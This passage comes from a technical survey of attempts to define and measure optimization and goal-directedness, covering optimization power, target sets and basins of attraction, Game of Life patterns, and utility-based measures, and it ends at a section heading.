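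A commenter named Toby then asked about two tasks, each requiring an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, which leaves only two solutions, all zeros or all ones. A program that finds one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds pleasant. This task has many more solutions, so it earns a lower score, but it seems to need much more intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that the first task would be harder for someone who guessed at random and learned only whether each guess was right. Another commenter replied that the first task would still be much easier if the solver learned how close each guess was.

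Yudkowsky's defence makes the measure consistent by treating random selection as the standard of difficulty. But most of Legg's point still holds, since few real optimizers search at random. A high score shows that a system reached a rare outcome, but not how capable the system is. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) complains that discussions of the measure also ignore computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

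### Opportunity and ability

A person with more money or better tools can reach outcomes that others cannot. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written several criticisms of the measure, noted that a foolish king would have more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He did not consider this a flaw, because the measure is meant to capture what a system can do in practice. Yudkowsky similarly says that a man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful but no less intelligent. Armstrong's overall view in the 2014 discussion was that optimization power is a good informal concept, and a better one than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

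The discussion of MacDermott's article includes a more difficult example. Someone stands in front of two buttons. One produces the best possible world by that person's own ordering, and the other produces a taco. The first seems to earn a vastly higher score, though both buttons are equally easy to press. A taco is also easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but it scores the same in both places if we count possible outcomes without considering where the person is.

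The default distribution solves part of this problem. A taco is less likely to turn up in a desert, so obtaining one there scores more. For the buttons, the score depends on the default. If the default is that someone presses a button at random, each outcome has a probability of 1/2, so the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. If the default is that nobody presses either button, the best world is almost impossible, so its score is enormous. Under the first default, the score measures only the person's choice between the buttons, while under the second it also includes the work of whoever built the buttons.

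The critic who proposed the example considered a default distribution but said that choosing the right one is "the entire problem". To know that a taco is unlikely in a desert, an observer must already understand much of what makes it hard to get one. Another participant answered that optimization belongs to the whole system, including the environment. If one part seems responsible, an observer can ask what that part would do in other surroundings. This would help separate the king's contribution from his kingdom's, but it requires scores from many situations instead of one.

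### Whose default?

The most persistent disagreement is about whether the default distribution describes the world or only an observer's beliefs. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that learning how an optimizer works would seem to make it less of an optimizer. A programmer who knows what their search algorithm will find is not surprised by the result. Someone who knew everything would never be surprised, so for them nothing would be an optimizer. Baker compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis that atoms exist predicts what we see, which would tell us very little about what an atom is.

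One reply was that the measure depends on how surprised the observer would be if they believed there was no optimizer, not on how surprised they actually are. A programmer can be certain that an algorithm will find the shortest route and still think that a random route would almost never be as short. The same participant added that Yudkowsky's number measures how much optimization is happening, just as length measures how big an object is, and that neither has to define the thing it measures.

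Another reply used the tidying robot. Its score of 11 bits depends on uncertainty about how the room would have turned out without the robot, not on uncertainty about the robot, and learning more about that outcome can raise the score. If the builder became more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, and lowered the probability of a tidy room from 1/2048 to 1/4096, the robot would score 12 bits.

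A critic objected that if we knew everything about the world, we would know that the robot tidies the room, and it would make no sense to ask what would have happened otherwise. The defender of the measure replied that the objection would rule out any definition that uses counterfactuals, and that an experiment could replace the imagined alternative. The experimenter would make the room untidy in the same way twice, first with the robot and then without it, and record what happens each time.

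This is a good answer to the claim that the default exists only in the observer's mind, because two people who disagree can run the test and look at the room. But it does not settle every choice. Estimating a probability of 1/2048 would take thousands of trials without the robot, and the starting conditions would have to vary. If every trial began in exactly the same state and physics were deterministic, the room would always end up the same. The default probability of a tidy room would then be either 1, giving the robot 0 bits, or 0, giving it an infinite score. Full knowledge therefore does not necessarily make the optimizer disappear, but it removes the finite, nonzero scores that make the measure useful.

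The experimenter also has to decide what "without the robot" means. They could take the robot away, leave it switched off or make its motors run at random. Random movements might knock things over, making a tidy room less likely than if the robot were absent and so raising the working robot's score. Even if everyone agrees on the comparison, something with a high score may not be goal-directed. A bottle cap would also score high if the observer ranked "the water stays in the bottle" first. Yudkowsky would say that the cap is easy enough to explain mechanically, but that is a separate condition, which the score doesn't measure.

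### Rarity and benefit

Optimization power shows how rare it would be to do as well by default, which is different from how good the outcome is. In the example with eight outcomes, the best one scores 3 bits whether it is slightly better than the second best or a thousand times better. This can lead the measure to favour the worse of two actions. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4:

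| Action | Expected utility | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the middle outcome certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Gives even chances of the best and worst outcomes | 2 | 0.79 bits |

An optimizer with these utilities would choose the first action, but the second has more optimization power. The rare best outcome adds so much to the measure that it outweighs an even chance of the worst outcome. Later measures that use the whole utility function are meant to avoid this.

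The score also leaves out whatever an optimizer would have had anyway. Someone whose favorite way to spend an evening is watching television, and who would almost certainly have done so by default, scores close to 0 bits despite getting exactly what they want. A guided missile that hits a distant target may score many bits, even though it destroys itself, because almost nothing launched at random would have hit the target. Both outcomes are at the top of the ordering that the observer has to supply before the calculation can begin, and this ordering is the only sense of "good" that the calculation uses.

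## Target sets and basins of attraction, 2018 to 2021

Optimization power compares an outcome with what would probably have happened by default. Under other, similar definitions, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or behaved at random. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan argued that ordinary objects can pass this test without optimizing the quantity.

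### The bottle cap and the liver

The bottle cap example came from the researcher Abram Demski. The cap passes the test, but it is only a rigid object, and its designer did the optimizing. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's definition already excludes the cap because it has a simple mechanical description.

Filan's own liver has no such simple description. If it failed, he would soon be too ill to work, and his bank balance would fall. Hardly anything the liver could do differently would make him much richer. By the comparison test, it is therefore very good at optimizing his bank balance. Filan thinks this is the wrong way to describe an organ that breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps with digestion. Evolution shaped livers in ways that keep people alive, and people need to be alive to earn money.

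Readers of the article suggested several repairs. One was to trace how an effect comes about. The liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so we should call it an optimizer of health. Another was to require an optimizer to sense what it optimizes and to have more than one way of responding. A bottle cap senses nothing, and the liver senses the blood but not the bank account. Another reader imagined a superintelligent cap, with its own tools, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Both this cap and an ordinary one stay on if the bottle falls over, but only the superintelligent one stays on when a person tries to unscrew it. On this view, an optimizer succeeds in a wide range of circumstances, including hostile ones.

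Filan wanted a definition based on how a system works inside. He worried that programmers who use machine learning to produce a controller might get one that does its own optimizing, toward a goal they did not intend. Ideally, they could find this out from the code without running it. For example, gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step uphill, and a reader can tell from the code that each step improves the result. In a later review of the article, he wrote that he knew of no general definition of this kind.

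The comparison test can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan adapted a thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which a person seems responsible for a choice even though she could not have done otherwise. Suppose a room has a spare thermostat that takes over whenever the main one stops. The main thermostat holds the room at 20 °C, but removing it would not change the temperature, so the comparison test does not count it as an optimizer.

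### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint stopped asking which part of the world is the optimizer. He considered a whole physical system, including both the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it acts on. His definition uses three sets:

- the configuration space, which is the set of all physical arrangements the system could be in, or its state space;
- the target set, which is a small set of those states; and
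- the basin of attraction, a larger set of states from which the system tends to move into the target set.

A system is an optimizing system if it keeps tending toward the same target set when something disturbs it along the way. This criterion resembles the plasticity and persistence that Nagel and Sommerhoff used to identify goals. It depends on whether the system would recover from a disturbance, whereas optimization power depends on how improbable the final state is.

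Flint's clearest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. The program looks for the lowest point of the function

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

which is 0 when x² = 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves a small distance downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The slope here is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After about 1,300 steps, the estimate is within a billionth of the square root of 2. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would not recover like this. If someone overwrites an important variable in a web server while it is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page.

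Flint says this basin of attraction includes every number the computer can store, but his code's basin is smaller. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program converges to the negative square root. With 0, the slope is also 0 and the program stops at once. With 100, the next estimate is about −3,899, and later estimates are even further away. This mistake in the example doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an outer rim and that an optimizing system "dies" when it goes beyond it.

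### The ball, the robot and the tree

A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone moves it on the way down. But it cannot get past a barrier, and it would not roll if someone reshaped it into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, so the system with the robot has the same target but is more robust. He regards this as a difference of degree.

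The robot also introduces new weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop the ball from rolling. Flipping a different bit might reverse the sign of a calculation, so that the robot carries the ball to the highest point instead. This makes the robot highly retargetable, unlike the valley. Flint defines retargetability as the extent to which a microscopic change can give a system a new target set while leaving it an optimizing system.

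His remaining measure is duality, the extent to which we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. This is easy for the robot and the ball but not for a tree. Flint imagines a tree in a sealed 100-metre cube of soil and air. The target set contains the states in which the tree has grown as large as it can, and the basin includes every state with a living tree or a viable seed. The tree keeps growing if someone moves the soil or strips off some leaves, and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down. The DNA is hard to single out as the part that optimizes, because every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. A tree is also harder to retarget than a robot, because someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once to give it leaves of a different shape.

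Flint excludes a satellite because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. He also excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if the target set is every state in which the balls have stopped, they reach it from any starting motion. When a commenter argued that the table qualifies, Flint agreed that in one sense it does, just as a ball rolling down a hill does.

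The bottle cap more clearly fails to meet the definition. Its target set and its basin are the same set of states, those in which the water is inside the bottle. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

In Flint's account, a person who works to earn money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. He does not say whether the liver itself is an optimizer, and argues that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that he was happy to call the liver an optimizer of bodily processes and had only denied that it optimizes for income. Flint's definition cannot settle this, because it gives a target to the whole system and not to its parts.

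Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested accounting for parts again by saying that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. On its own, this brings back Filan's problem, because adding a liver to the rest of an ambitious person produces a system that earns money. Shah noticed a similar problem with accounting software, which produces correct accounts only with a person's help. He suggested requiring the system to reach its target even if the people in it behave differently. This would exclude the liver, because it would work just as well if transplanted into a monk who had taken a vow of poverty, but the resulting system would not earn money.

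### How small is a small target?

The target set has to be small compared with the basin, but their sizes depend on how an observer describes the system. One commenter pointed out that an observer could add irrelevant variables. Suppose a system contains twenty switches that always return to "off". The switches have about a million possible settings, so including them makes the basin about a million times larger while the target set stays the same size. The system then looks like a much stronger optimizer, although it does nothing more interesting.

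Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a problem from physics. When a ball comes to rest, its energy of motion turns into heat. There are vastly more ways to spread that energy among the molecules of the ball and the ground than to keep it in the ball's motion, so if we count every arrangement of molecules, the states in which the ball is at rest far outnumber those in which it is rolling. The target set is small only if we ignore the heat and count just the ball's possible positions and speeds.

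Flint counts molecular arrangements when he says that the universe as a whole is at most a very weak optimizing system, because nearly all of its possible arrangements are already close to the disordered state it is moving toward. The same way of counting would exclude the ball in the valley. The definition therefore needs a rule for choosing which features of a system to count, and Flint does not provide one.

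### Attractors, black holes and agents

A reviewer of the essay objected that the definition was not new. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a set of states toward which a system tends to move from a wide range of starting points, called its basin. The reviewer added that Flint did not need a separate condition about disturbances, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target set anyway. Flint had already acknowledged that his concept was very close to an attractor. His addition is mostly in how he applies the concept, insisting that the system include the computer, robot or person that does the work.

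Attractors are also very common. The researcher Richard Ngo relayed Ramana Kumar's example of someone putting a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy. The galaxy then seems to be an optimizing system whose target is a really big black hole in the middle. Flint accepted this and said that a large planet would have the same effect on smaller planets nearby. Like the ball, the black hole does not respond meaningfully to obstacles, so its robustness is low. Flint concluded that he had not yet produced a good definition of agency.

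The reviewer thought the definition should also require learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, a pandemic and runaway global warming would belong in the same category as a dangerous AI system, although they need very different solutions. Flint treats agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, but he does not explain what sets them apart. Robustness accounts for some of the difference, since a robot that can handle many obstacles can also handle many environments. But a robot might do this because its designer anticipated every obstacle, and the definition would not distinguish it from one that learned about them as it went.

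### Goals that have no target set

Ngo also asked about someone whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. However fast they are going, they will try to go faster, so no set of states counts as reaching the goal. Flint's discussion of the liver has the same problem, since the target there is a high bank balance with no upper limit. An observer could choose a threshold, such as 100 km/h, but a car that reached 101 km/h would then count as doing just as well as one that reached 300 km/h. The reviewer similarly noted that a system is either in a target set or not, whereas utility and optimization power come in degrees.

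Ngo and Shah therefore suggested replacing the target set with a utility function and looking for systems that tend to increase it despite disturbances. Flint worried that an observer could then find a suitable function for any system. Ngo doubted this and gave the example of a rock in a box. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing happens in response, so it is hard to see what the rock could be increasing. Flint answered that a constant function would fit the rock. A target set containing every state would fit it too, but the target would then be as large as the basin, showing that no optimization is taking place. A definition based on utility needs a comparable way to score the rock's optimization as zero.

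Flint suggested requiring the utility function to have one or more local optima with large basins of attraction. This rules out the constant function, but it also turns the local optima into a target set. A goal such as "as fast as possible" has no local optimum, so this requirement still excludes it. Flint recognised this and said that a measure able to handle Ngo's traveller could not depend on the size or shape of a peak, but the discussion ended without producing such a measure.

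### Solving a problem in one pass

Some programs find an optimum without approaching it gradually. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, described a program that uses algebra to find the point where a function's slope is zero. To minimise x² − 6x + 10, for example, it would work out that the slope is 2x − 6, set this to zero and print 3. It never holds a rough estimate that it could improve. If someone changes the stored 6 to an 8 partway through, it prints 4 without correcting the error. Mathematicians would still say that it solves an optimization problem.

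Flint conceded that his definition departs from ordinary usage here. He pointed out that one-pass methods are rare in practice because they handle errors badly. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves a set of equations in a fixed series of steps. If a bit flips during the calculation, the error grows as it continues, whereas a method that repeatedly improves an estimate will remove the error. Flint was mainly interested in processes that keep driving the world toward a target, whether or not "optimization" was the best name for them.

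Another commenter tried to include one-pass programs by looking only at the place in memory where the program writes its answer. That place could hold anything at the start but holds only the correct answer at the end, so a large basin leads to a small target set. Wentworth replied that this is true of any program with a fixed output, including those that optimize nothing. The commenter accepted that nearly every program would then count. Flint's original position seems better because, although it excludes some programs that solve optimization problems, it distinguishes systems that correct errors from systems that do not.

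### Exact patterns in the Game of Life

Words such as "small" and "disturbance" are hard to make precise for trees and billiard tables. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) tried to define robustness and retargetability in a much simpler world, John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The rules do not distinguish an agent from its environment.

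Krakovna and Kumar matched some of Flint's examples with patterns in the game:

| Flint's example | Pattern in the game | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, a square of four live cells that stays as it is | No |
| Satellite | Glider, a small shape that travels diagonally | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater, a shape that destroys certain gliders that hit it and then recovers | Yes |
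| Ball in a valley with a robot | An eater that moves around looking for patterns to destroy (hypothetical) | Yes |

In their framework, both an agent and its surroundings are patterns of cells. To test a pattern p, an observer places it on a board that already contains other cells, called a context. The pattern replaces only the cells in its own area. The observer then runs the game. The target set is a property P, defined as a set of boards. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if the game reaches a board in P from every context in C. The basin of attraction is the largest such set of contexts. A stricter version would also require the board to stay in P.

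For an eater, C might contain boards with gliders heading toward it along the right path, and P might contain only the board on which the eater is alone. The observer can move the same pattern between contexts, and so can test a part of the world separately from its surroundings, much as in the liver transplant example.

The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more the pattern looks like an optimizer. Krakovna and Kumar considered measuring the size of a set by counting its boards or by the length of the shortest program that describes it, but they did not find a satisfactory measure. The danger of circularity also remains, because if P includes every board on which the observer could start, the game begins in P and any pattern is robust for P in every context.

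Whether the block is robust depends on which disturbances are considered. If someone removes one of its four cells, the remaining three each have two live neighbours and survive, while the empty corner has three and comes alive, restoring the block in one step. If someone instead adds a live cell that touches one corner of the block, the pattern permanently turns into a different, five-cell shape. Krakovna and Kumar acknowledged in the discussion of their article that the block can recover from losing a cell, although their table classes it with the bottle cap.

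They first classed the empty board as an optimizing system, because one or two stray live cells soon die and leave it empty again. But stray cells also die in the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify by the same standard. They removed the example because a definition that included everything would not be interesting.

"Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life" (2021) calls a pattern retargetable if small changes would make it robust for different properties. A glider gun keeps producing gliders, and rotating it can send them into any quarter of the board. Rotation changes many cells but is easy to describe, so whether the change is small depends on how we measure it. A pattern that works as a general computer is even easier to retarget, since a new input produces a new output.

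This led Krakovna and Kumar to suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, then some contexts will contain something that makes that change, such as a glider that hits the computer's input. The pattern will then pursue the wrong target. Flint's robot has the same weakness, because the bit that lets its owner change its goal can also flip by accident. Krakovna and Kumar left the extent of this conflict as an open question.

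### Whether the target is good for the ball

When the ball reaches the bottom of the valley, it is in its target set, but it is no better off than it was halfway up. It is no more intact, and it has no interests that its position could serve. If a ball can have any control over what happens next, it has less at the bottom, because it can no longer roll anywhere by itself. In Flint's framework, it is also unclear what would benefit from reaching the target, because the system consists of the ball and the valley together.

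The robot is a better candidate, since it has working parts that can break. But flipping one bit can make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, and it will still need the same battery, wiring and repairs. If the target showed what was good for the robot, flipping that bit would reverse what was good for it without changing anything it needs. The target set also includes states in which the robot is a wreck, as long as the ball is at the bottom. If the robot knocks down a barrier and the rubble crushes it, the ball can still roll past to the bottom. The system has then reached its target, but it can't get the ball past another barrier.

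Flint calls leaving the basin of attraction death, but it does not always involve harm. The tree dies in the ordinary sense when it leaves, because its basin consists of the states that contain a viable tree. If someone carries the ball out of the valley, the system has also died in Flint's sense, but the ball is undamaged.

A target can be the opposite of what a system needs. One critic of the definition described an animal that has run out of food. Whatever its starting weight, it gets thinner until it has almost no fat left, so an observer could call it an optimizing system with extreme thinness as its target, even though it is searching desperately for food.

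## Measures built on utility functions, 2021 to 2024

Ngo and Shah suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which allows for goals with no upper limit. But Flint was right to worry that an observer could find a suitable function for any system.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose an observer knows what a robot would do after every possible history, meaning the full record of what it has sensed and done so far. The observer can then define:

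U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step, the most any behaviour can score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies this to a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose twitching is optimal under this function.

The construction needs a small change if the robot can end its own run. Suppose it twitches twice and then switches itself off, earning 3 in total. It would lose 1 by staying on at the third step, but might earn more later. The observer can prevent that later gain by giving 0 for every step after the robot first departs from its actual behaviour.

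Rohin Shah used this construction to argue that a system can maximize expected utility without having goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument as two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between consistent choice and goals.

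Consistency rules out some behaviour if we limit what the utility function can depend on. Suppose a trader will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. After three swaps, the trader has the original fruit and three cents less. No utility function over fruit and money fits these choices unless it counts losing money as a gain. A utility function over whole histories fits them because it can rank the history with three swaps highest.

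The limit excludes real goals that depend on history. A runner may want to win without cheating, and a photograph of the finish cannot show whether the runner cheated. Shah argued that the mathematics of expected utility does not supply such a limit. Others replied that training and natural selection often do. Both tend to reward results, so they eliminate systems that waste resources by going in circles. This is a good reason to expect many systems to have goals, but it depends on how those systems arose.

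### Separating values from competence

Limiting the utility function does not reveal what a system wants if the system may be bad at getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

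For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state cannot rule out a single reward function. For example, these pairs all fit someone who buys coffee every morning:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
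|---|---|---|
| Fairly competent | Coffee is good | She likes coffee and usually gets it |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always makes the worst choice |
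| The fairly competent planner, reversed | Coffee is bad | She hates coffee and usually fails to avoid it |

Simplicity, which Altair and Yudkowsky used to rule out contrived targets, does not single out one pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can recover the policy from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the pairs in which she wants nothing, is perfectly rational or always chooses the worst option need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are all close to that minimum. The pairs for the coffee lover and the coffee hater also have nearly the same complexity, because a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

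Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A critic replied that this shows only that human behaviour is complicated. If people do combine wants with imperfect planning, that combination may be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The critic added that the same reasoning would undermine physics, because a "law" that lists every event is also only a few lines longer than the list. The objection to the conjecture is fair, but it doesn't give a way to tell the coffee lover from the coffee hater, because their descriptions are almost equally short.

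To separate them, an observer needs beliefs about what counts as roughly rational, which observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. A common one is noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent makes mistakes but makes serious ones less often. This rules out the coffee hater. It works poorly when people make the same serious mistake repeatedly, because the mistake then looks like something they want.

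### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility to information theory. An efficient code designed for a probability distribution q uses −log₂ q(x) bits to describe outcome x, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. Wentworth chose a distribution in which better outcomes are more likely. In base 2, it is:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

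Here u(x) is the utility of x, and Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over every outcome y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the length of each description:

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

An action leads to various outcomes with various probabilities. Averaging over them gives:

expected description length = log₂ Z − expected utility

Since Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. For example, a builder who turns a pile of lumber into a house gives the world a shorter description in a code that assigns high probability to houses.

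It is tempting to treat the bits saved as a measure of optimization. But the number of bits depends on the scale of the utilities, which is arbitrary. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Then 2^u is 1, 2 and 4, and Z is 7. If we double the utilities, 2^u is 1, 4 and 16, and Z is 21:

| Outcome | Utility | Description length | Doubled utility | New description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
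| Worst | 0 | 2.81 bits | 0 | 4.39 bits |
| Middle | 1 | 1.81 bits | 2 | 2.39 bits |
| Best | 2 | 0.81 bits | 4 | 0.39 bits |

Moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits on the first scale and 4 on the second, although both scales represent the same preferences. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that the equivalence is exact but does not measure optimization, because the bits are only units of utility.

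Wentworth had already noted that each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions, one for each scale. He was mainly interested in interpreting goals. The expected description length is the entropy of the outcomes plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for q rather than the actual distribution. If the entropy is fixed, maximizing utility means making the world resemble q as closely as possible.

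This interpretation is only partly right if the entropy can change. In the first example, an optimizer that matched q exactly would produce the three outcomes with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the average description would be 1.38 bits long. Making the best outcome certain would reduce the average length to 0.81 bits.

If each additional paperclip is worth 1 and there is no limit to their number, Z is infinite, and so is every description length. But the differences between description lengths remain finite, so one more paperclip still saves 1 bit. Using these differences would also work for Ngo's traveller, who wants to go as fast as possible.

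### The search for a measure without a scale

In May 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that uses utilities but does not depend on their scale. They wanted a second-best outcome to score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Optimization power gives both cases the same score.

Their proposal measures every utility from that of the worst outcome, w. If p is the default distribution, then:

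score of x = −log₂ (A / B)

- A is the sum of p(y) × (u(y) − u(w)) over every outcome y that is at least as good as x.
- B is the same sum over all outcomes.

If three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best one accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Doubling the utilities or adding 100 to each leaves this score unchanged. But the formula fails the test that motivated it. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to either sum, so the second best always scores 0, no matter how good it is.

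MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure for another reason: it depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability 0 changes the best outcome's share to 1,004/3,007 and raises its score to 1.58 bits. They wrote that such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, but under the formula the score instead approaches ordinary optimization power, which is also about 1.58 bits here. The measure still fails, because a very bad outcome that cannot happen can make the differences in utility between possible outcomes irrelevant.

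A reader suggested measuring utilities from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. If the status quo means the default expected utility, the gains and losses cancel, so B is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

### Six requirements

In August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out what a measure should do when an action changes the default distribution p into a new distribution:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should not make the score jump.
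- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should not change the score.
- Adding the same number to every utility should not change it either.
- The score should be 0 if expected utility stays the same.
- A higher expected utility should always give a higher score.
- If someone randomizes between two actions, the score should be the weighted average of their scores.

They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", meaning it should reveal something expected utility does not, without depending on oddities such as impossible outcomes.

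The six formal requirements leave very little room. By the averaging requirement, the score of an action must be the average of some score f(x) for each outcome. Because higher expected utility must always give a higher score, averages of f must rank every gamble exactly as expected utility does. The theorem behind utility functions says that two functions can do this only if one is a rescaled version of the other, so f(x) = k × u(x) + c, with k positive. Since the score must be 0 when nothing improves, c is −k times the default expected utility. This gives:

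score = k × (new expected utility − default expected utility)

The requirements about scale mean that k must halve when the utilities double. For instance, k could be 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the default average is 7/3, so guaranteeing the best outcome gives a score of (4 − 7/3)/4, or about 0.42.

The six requirements are therefore compatible, but the only measure that satisfies them is the gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel did not find this measure interesting, and it can also give weird results. Adding the impossible outcome at −1,000 makes the gap 251 times larger, which reduces the score from 0.42 to less than 0.002. They acknowledged that a more subtle choice of k might produce a useful measure, so the proof is strong evidence against one but does not quite rule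 it out.

One reader questioned the requirement that higher expected utility always scores higher. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The robbery seems to require more optimization, but it would score lower. The reply was that we might want to credit only useful optimization. The disagreement is about whether the measure should capture how difficult an outcome is to achieve, as optimization power was meant to, or how desirable it is, which the six requirements favour.

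### Garrabrant's proposal

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging requirement. His measure defines an action's disturbance as how far it moves the probabilities from the default, whether or not the change is an improvement. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility. An action that changes a lot for little benefit therefore gets a low score.

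MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure disturbance. For actions that improve expected utility, this gives:

score = the minimum of Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/r(x))

The minimum is over every distribution r with at least as much expected utility as the action. A similar term covers actions that make things worse. Its size is the smallest disturbance needed to return to the default expected utility, and it counts as negative.

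Suppose a room has a 1/4 chance of being tidy by default. A robot that raises the chance to 3/4 scores 0.79 bits. If someone flips a coin each day to decide whether to switch the robot on, the chance of a tidy room is 1/2. The averaging requirement would give this arrangement half the robot's score, or 0.40 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives 0.19.

This measure satisfies the other five requirements. Its main drawback is that it can score a whole distribution but cannot break the score down into contributions from individual outcomes. A robot that always tidied the room would also score infinity, because the formula divides by the zero probability of an untidy room. Swapping p and r in the formula would give this robot 2 bits, the same as its optimization power. The choice of disturbance measure therefore matters a lot, and the proposal does not specify which one is right.

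### Orderings for optimizers, utilities for agents

Altair thought it was a mistake to start from utility when looking for a measure of optimization. In his view, optimization only requires a system's state to move up an ordering, and utility functions belong to agents, which use them to choose between uncertain outcomes.

He gave an example with five states ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. As with the Stanford Encyclopedia's gambles, the ranking alone does not settle which is better. An agent needs numbers for how good each state is to choose between the gambles, but gradient descent and natural selection don't make such choices. Gradient descent moves downhill, and natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out.

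Dovetail builds this distinction into its terminology. Any system that moves up an ordering can be measured by how far it moves and how long it takes. Measuring the movement in bits also requires probabilities, and expected utility applies only if some part of the system is an optimizer.

MacDermott replied that we could assign numbers to simple systems too. If a ball on a hillside ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could act as weights. But he admitted it would be circular to derive a utility function from the ball's behaviour and then use it to measure how well the ball optimizes. Another reader said an agent could choose between Altair's gambles at random, so having to choose does not prove it has a utility function.

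Altair's distinction explains why an ordering of outcomes is enough to measure optimization by a ball but not by a gambler. It also weakens the objection that optimization power can favour an action with lower expected utility, since that objection depends on the system caring about average utility. But any measure of optimization by agents that face uncertainty has to deal with the scale of their utilities.

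### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

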